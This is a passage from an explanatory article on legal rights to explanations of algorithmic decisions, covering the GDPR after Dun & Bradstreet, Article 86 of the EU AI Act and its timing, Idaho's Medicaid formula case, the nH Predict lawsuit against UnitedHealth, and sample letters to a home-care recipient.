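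That largely settles the old dispute in favour of a right to explanation, at least for fully automated decisions. The word "actually" also matters because it rules out an account that sounds sensible but describes a different calculation. In the terms used for explanation methods, the court requires faithfulness as well as clarity.

Companies can still object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, but they can't simply refuse to give one. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes the solution as *in camera* (private) proceedings, in which the company gives the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the secret against the person's rights and decides what she may see. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would endanger a business secret.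 The CJEU ruled that a country can't decide the outcome in advance.

The customer may therefore never see the formula, and may have to trust that an official has compared it with the explanation. Few data protection authorities have enough staff to do this often.

### Who can use Article 86

The AI Act's right to explanation covers decisions that a person genuinely makes with software's advice, where the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't help much. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives this right to anyone subject to a decision that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

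She has to ask the deployer, which is the council or hospital using the software, not the company that made it. The deployer must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't mention the model's logic. It also sets no deadline, whereas an organisation normally has one month to answer a request under the GDPR. BEUC, the European consumer group that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under it must let people challenge decisions effectively, but the article doesn't set that standard.

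The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure such as power and water. The July 2026 amendments did not change the substance of that list, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

Point 5(d) of Annex III explicitly covers triage systems for emergency patients, as well as software that prioritises emergency calls. A triage system may also be a medical device, but according to the recitals of the amending regulation, one system can fall under both device law and Annex III.

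The Act also covers software that decides who is eligible for care, if a public authority uses it or someone uses it on the authority's behalf. Point 5(a) includes systems for judging whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, including health care, and for granting, reducing or withdrawing those benefits. The council's software fits that description closely, but the Act applies only if the software is AI. A fixed table of points that officials wrote by hand would probably fall outside the Act, even if it worked badly, but the GDPR would still cover it.

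A mole classifier sold as a medical device isn't covered. It is high-risk because Annex I lists medical device law, and Annex III has no entry for diagnosis. A patient could argue that software which discharges people from a public hospital's urgent pathway decides who is eligible to see a dermatologist. But Annex III goes by the maker's intended use, which here is classifying moles. An urgent referral for suspected cancer also isn't an emergency in the ordinary sense.

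A woman whose mole the software cleared would have to rely on the GDPR. She has a fairly good case if the software discharged her without human review. If a dermatologist reviewed the result and agreed, she would have to show that he drew strongly on the software, and she may have no way of finding out whether he did.

Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring, because consumer credit law has its own right to an explanation. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, a council could make a similar argument about fully automated decisions. Article 86 would then apply mainly to decisions in which a person took part.

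### Has Article 86 started to apply?

Article 86 of the EU AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), all remaining provisions of the Act that the July amendments hadn't postponed began to apply on that date. The amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Austrian Social Ministry's consumer manual *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) had given the same date for Article 86 before the amendments, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendments changed only the dates they mentioned.

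Perhaps hardly anyone can use Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk has been postponed until 2 December 2027. A lawyer for the woman could reply that anyone can read Annex III and see that her council's software is on the list.

The transitional rule is harder to get around. It exempts systems already on sale unless their design changes significantly. In the European Union's amended text, the exemption covers a system's operators, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) also notes, and the Act counts deployers as operators. Every system in use today was on the market before December 2027, so the rule, read literally, exempts the council from Article 86 for now. As a public authority, the council might not have to comply until August 2030.

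A court could read the rule more narrowly. The recital that explains it is about letting makers keep selling an unchanged product without new certification, and a council can explain a decision without certifying anything. But for someone who gets a letter this winter, sending a GDPR request is safer than relying on Article 86 alone.

### Idaho's secret formula

The United States has no general equivalent of these rights. People who lose public benefits there rely mostly on the constitutional right to due process, which requires the state to give them adequate notice and a fair chance to object before it takes away something they are entitled to.

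*K.W. v. Armstrong* tested that right in a dispute over a formula for setting care budgets. Idaho uses Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to pay for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community. In 2011 many of them learned that their budgets had fallen, some by 20% or 30%, although their needs hadn't changed. When lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union asked why, the state said the formula was a trade secret.

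They sued, and the case grew into a class action for about 4,000 people. A federal judge made the state disclose the formula. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the state from cutting budgets without adequate notice. Federal Medicaid rules already required a clear statement of the specific reasons for a cut, and a lower budget figure alone doesn't meet that requirement.

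Disclosure also let experts examine how the state had built the formula. Officials had thrown out about two-thirds of the historical records because of errors and gaps, and fitted the formula to the rest. The state's own tests had shown unexplained differences between regions. In March 2016 the judge, B. Lynn Winmill, ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, violating due process. The state later settled and agreed to develop a new system.

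Even if Idaho's letters had told each person exactly which answers had lowered their budget, the cuts would still have been unlawful because the formula didn't measure need well. But nobody outside the state government could have proved this flaw while the formula was secret.

### nH Predict and the promise of a doctor

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, has used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long its Medicare Advantage patients will need care after a hospital stay. The tool compares a patient with earlier ones to predict, for instance, the number of days in a nursing home. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run the public insurance for older people.

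In November 2023 the families of two men who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. One of the men, Gene Lokken, had broken his leg and ankle at 91. The insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after a few weeks, against his doctors' advice, and his family paid for about a year until his death. The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth let a tool called nH Predict override doctors. UnitedHealth replies that the tool only guides care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

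Patients win about nine in ten appeals, and the plaintiffs also claim this shows that the tool is wrong 90% of the time. The figure doesn't support that claim because, by the plaintiffs' own account, only about 0.2% of members appeal, and those who do probably have unusually strong cases. Out of 1,000 denials, that would be two appeals, and the other 998 denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong.

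In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth had promised in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. If software made them instead, the company may have broken that promise. Later that year the court refused UnitedHealth's request to narrow the questions covered in the first stage of evidence-gathering. Neither ruling decided how the company had used the tool.

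The families have had to sue to learn what role the software played. Article 86 would entitle them to ask this, but it might not help customers of an ordinary private insurer in Europe. Annex III covers software that assesses risk and sets prices for health insurance, but it doesn't mention software that decides when to stop paying.

In the United States, rules in force since 2024 require Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. The federal Medicare agency has said that a predicted length of stay isn't enough by itself to end someone's care. Denial letters must give specific reasons, but an insurer can comply by citing the patient's progress in therapy, without mentioning a prediction.

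### The home-care letter, rewritten

Suppose the assessor's form caused the cut. Last year's form recorded that the woman needs help getting from her bed to a chair, and this year's recorded that she doesn't. An answer that satisfied the GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet* might read:

> Our software calculated your hours from the form our assessor completed on 12 January. It used the answers about washing, meals, medicines and moving around. The form says that you can get from your bed to a chair without help. If it had said that you need help, as last year's form did, the software would have given you 40 hours. You can ask a member of staff to review this decision.

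She can answer this at once, because she held her daughter's arm to get to the chair that morning. But the council doesn't have to include all of it in the original letter, so she may have to ask for the rest and wait a month, by which time the cut will have taken effect.

Under Article 86, if a care manager made the decision, the council could write:

> A care manager decided to reduce your hours. She used software that recommends a number of hours based on your assessment, and she accepted its recommendation of 25. The main reason is that you no longer need help getting from your bed to a chair.

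From this version, she learns that a person was involved and added nothing, but not whether correcting the form would restore her hours.

If she lived in the United States and Medicaid paid for her care, the state would have to send something like this before the cut:

> On 1 March we will reduce your home care from 40 to 25 hours a week. Your assessment of 12 January found that you can get from your bed to a chair without help, and state rules provide these hours only to people who need that help. You can ask for a hearing. If you ask before 1 March, you will keep your 40 hours until we decide your appeal.

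A real notice would also cite the particular rule. It wouldn't have to mention software, and it explains less of the calculation than the GDPR answer does. But the notice's last sentence may help her more than any explanation, because she can't manage without care while she disputes the decision.

### Reasons and causes

The American letter gives a reason that supports the cut, while the GDPR answer describes what produced it. Górski argues that the law needs supporting reasons more than descriptions of what produced a decision, and calls the goal justifiable AI.

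Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how she defends it. We ask a judge for the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, so that the losing side can appeal, rather than for an account of what happened in her brain. Górski thinks technical explanations of software are closer to that account of the brain. Developers created them to find faults in models, and in earlier studies by Górski and others, lawyers who saw text with the influential passages highlighted didn't know how to interpret it. He calls compliance by such methods a "regulatory fiction", because a lender can meet the formal requirement by sending a customer a list of weights that she can't act on.

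The cause of a decision isn't a justification for it. Suppose a council told a woman, truthfully, that its software had given her six fewer hours of help because of her postcode. She would know what the software did but still have no reason why she should get less help than someone in another postcode. If the council also had to justify the reduction, it would probably have to admit that it couldn't.

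However, someone can write a justification for almost any result. Suppose the council, short of money, had the company retrain the software on cheaper care plans, and the form hardly affected the result. The council could send the same letter about the bed and the chair, because the form contains that answer and the rule supports a cut. But if the woman proved that she needs help and the council corrected the form, the software might still give her 26 hours.

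In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. They used a risk model to choose which applications to examine, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of applicants' nationality was discriminatory. Officials could correctly tell a family by letter that a document was missing without explaining why they had picked its file.

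Górski accepts that a decision-maker's real motives, such as bias or intuition, can differ from the reasons she gives. We put up with this from judges because we have no choice, but the council could test its software's reasons before it sends the letter. It could change one answer on the form, run the model again and see whether the 40 hours come back. If they don't, the bed and the chair weren't the reason for the cut.

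That check matters more if software also writes the letters. Górski suggests that a language model could draft justifications from the case file and the output of technical explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to limit its mistakes. The drafts would probably be clear and polite, but in the mole experiment by Xu and colleagues, written reasons from a language model did lay people the most harm when the software was wrong. Someone who depends on the council for her care is also poorly placed to challenge a fluent letter.

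Even a letter that passed the check would cover only one woman's hours. In Idaho, the lawyers showed that the whole formula was unsound by examining the records behind it, and no single person's letter could have contained those records.
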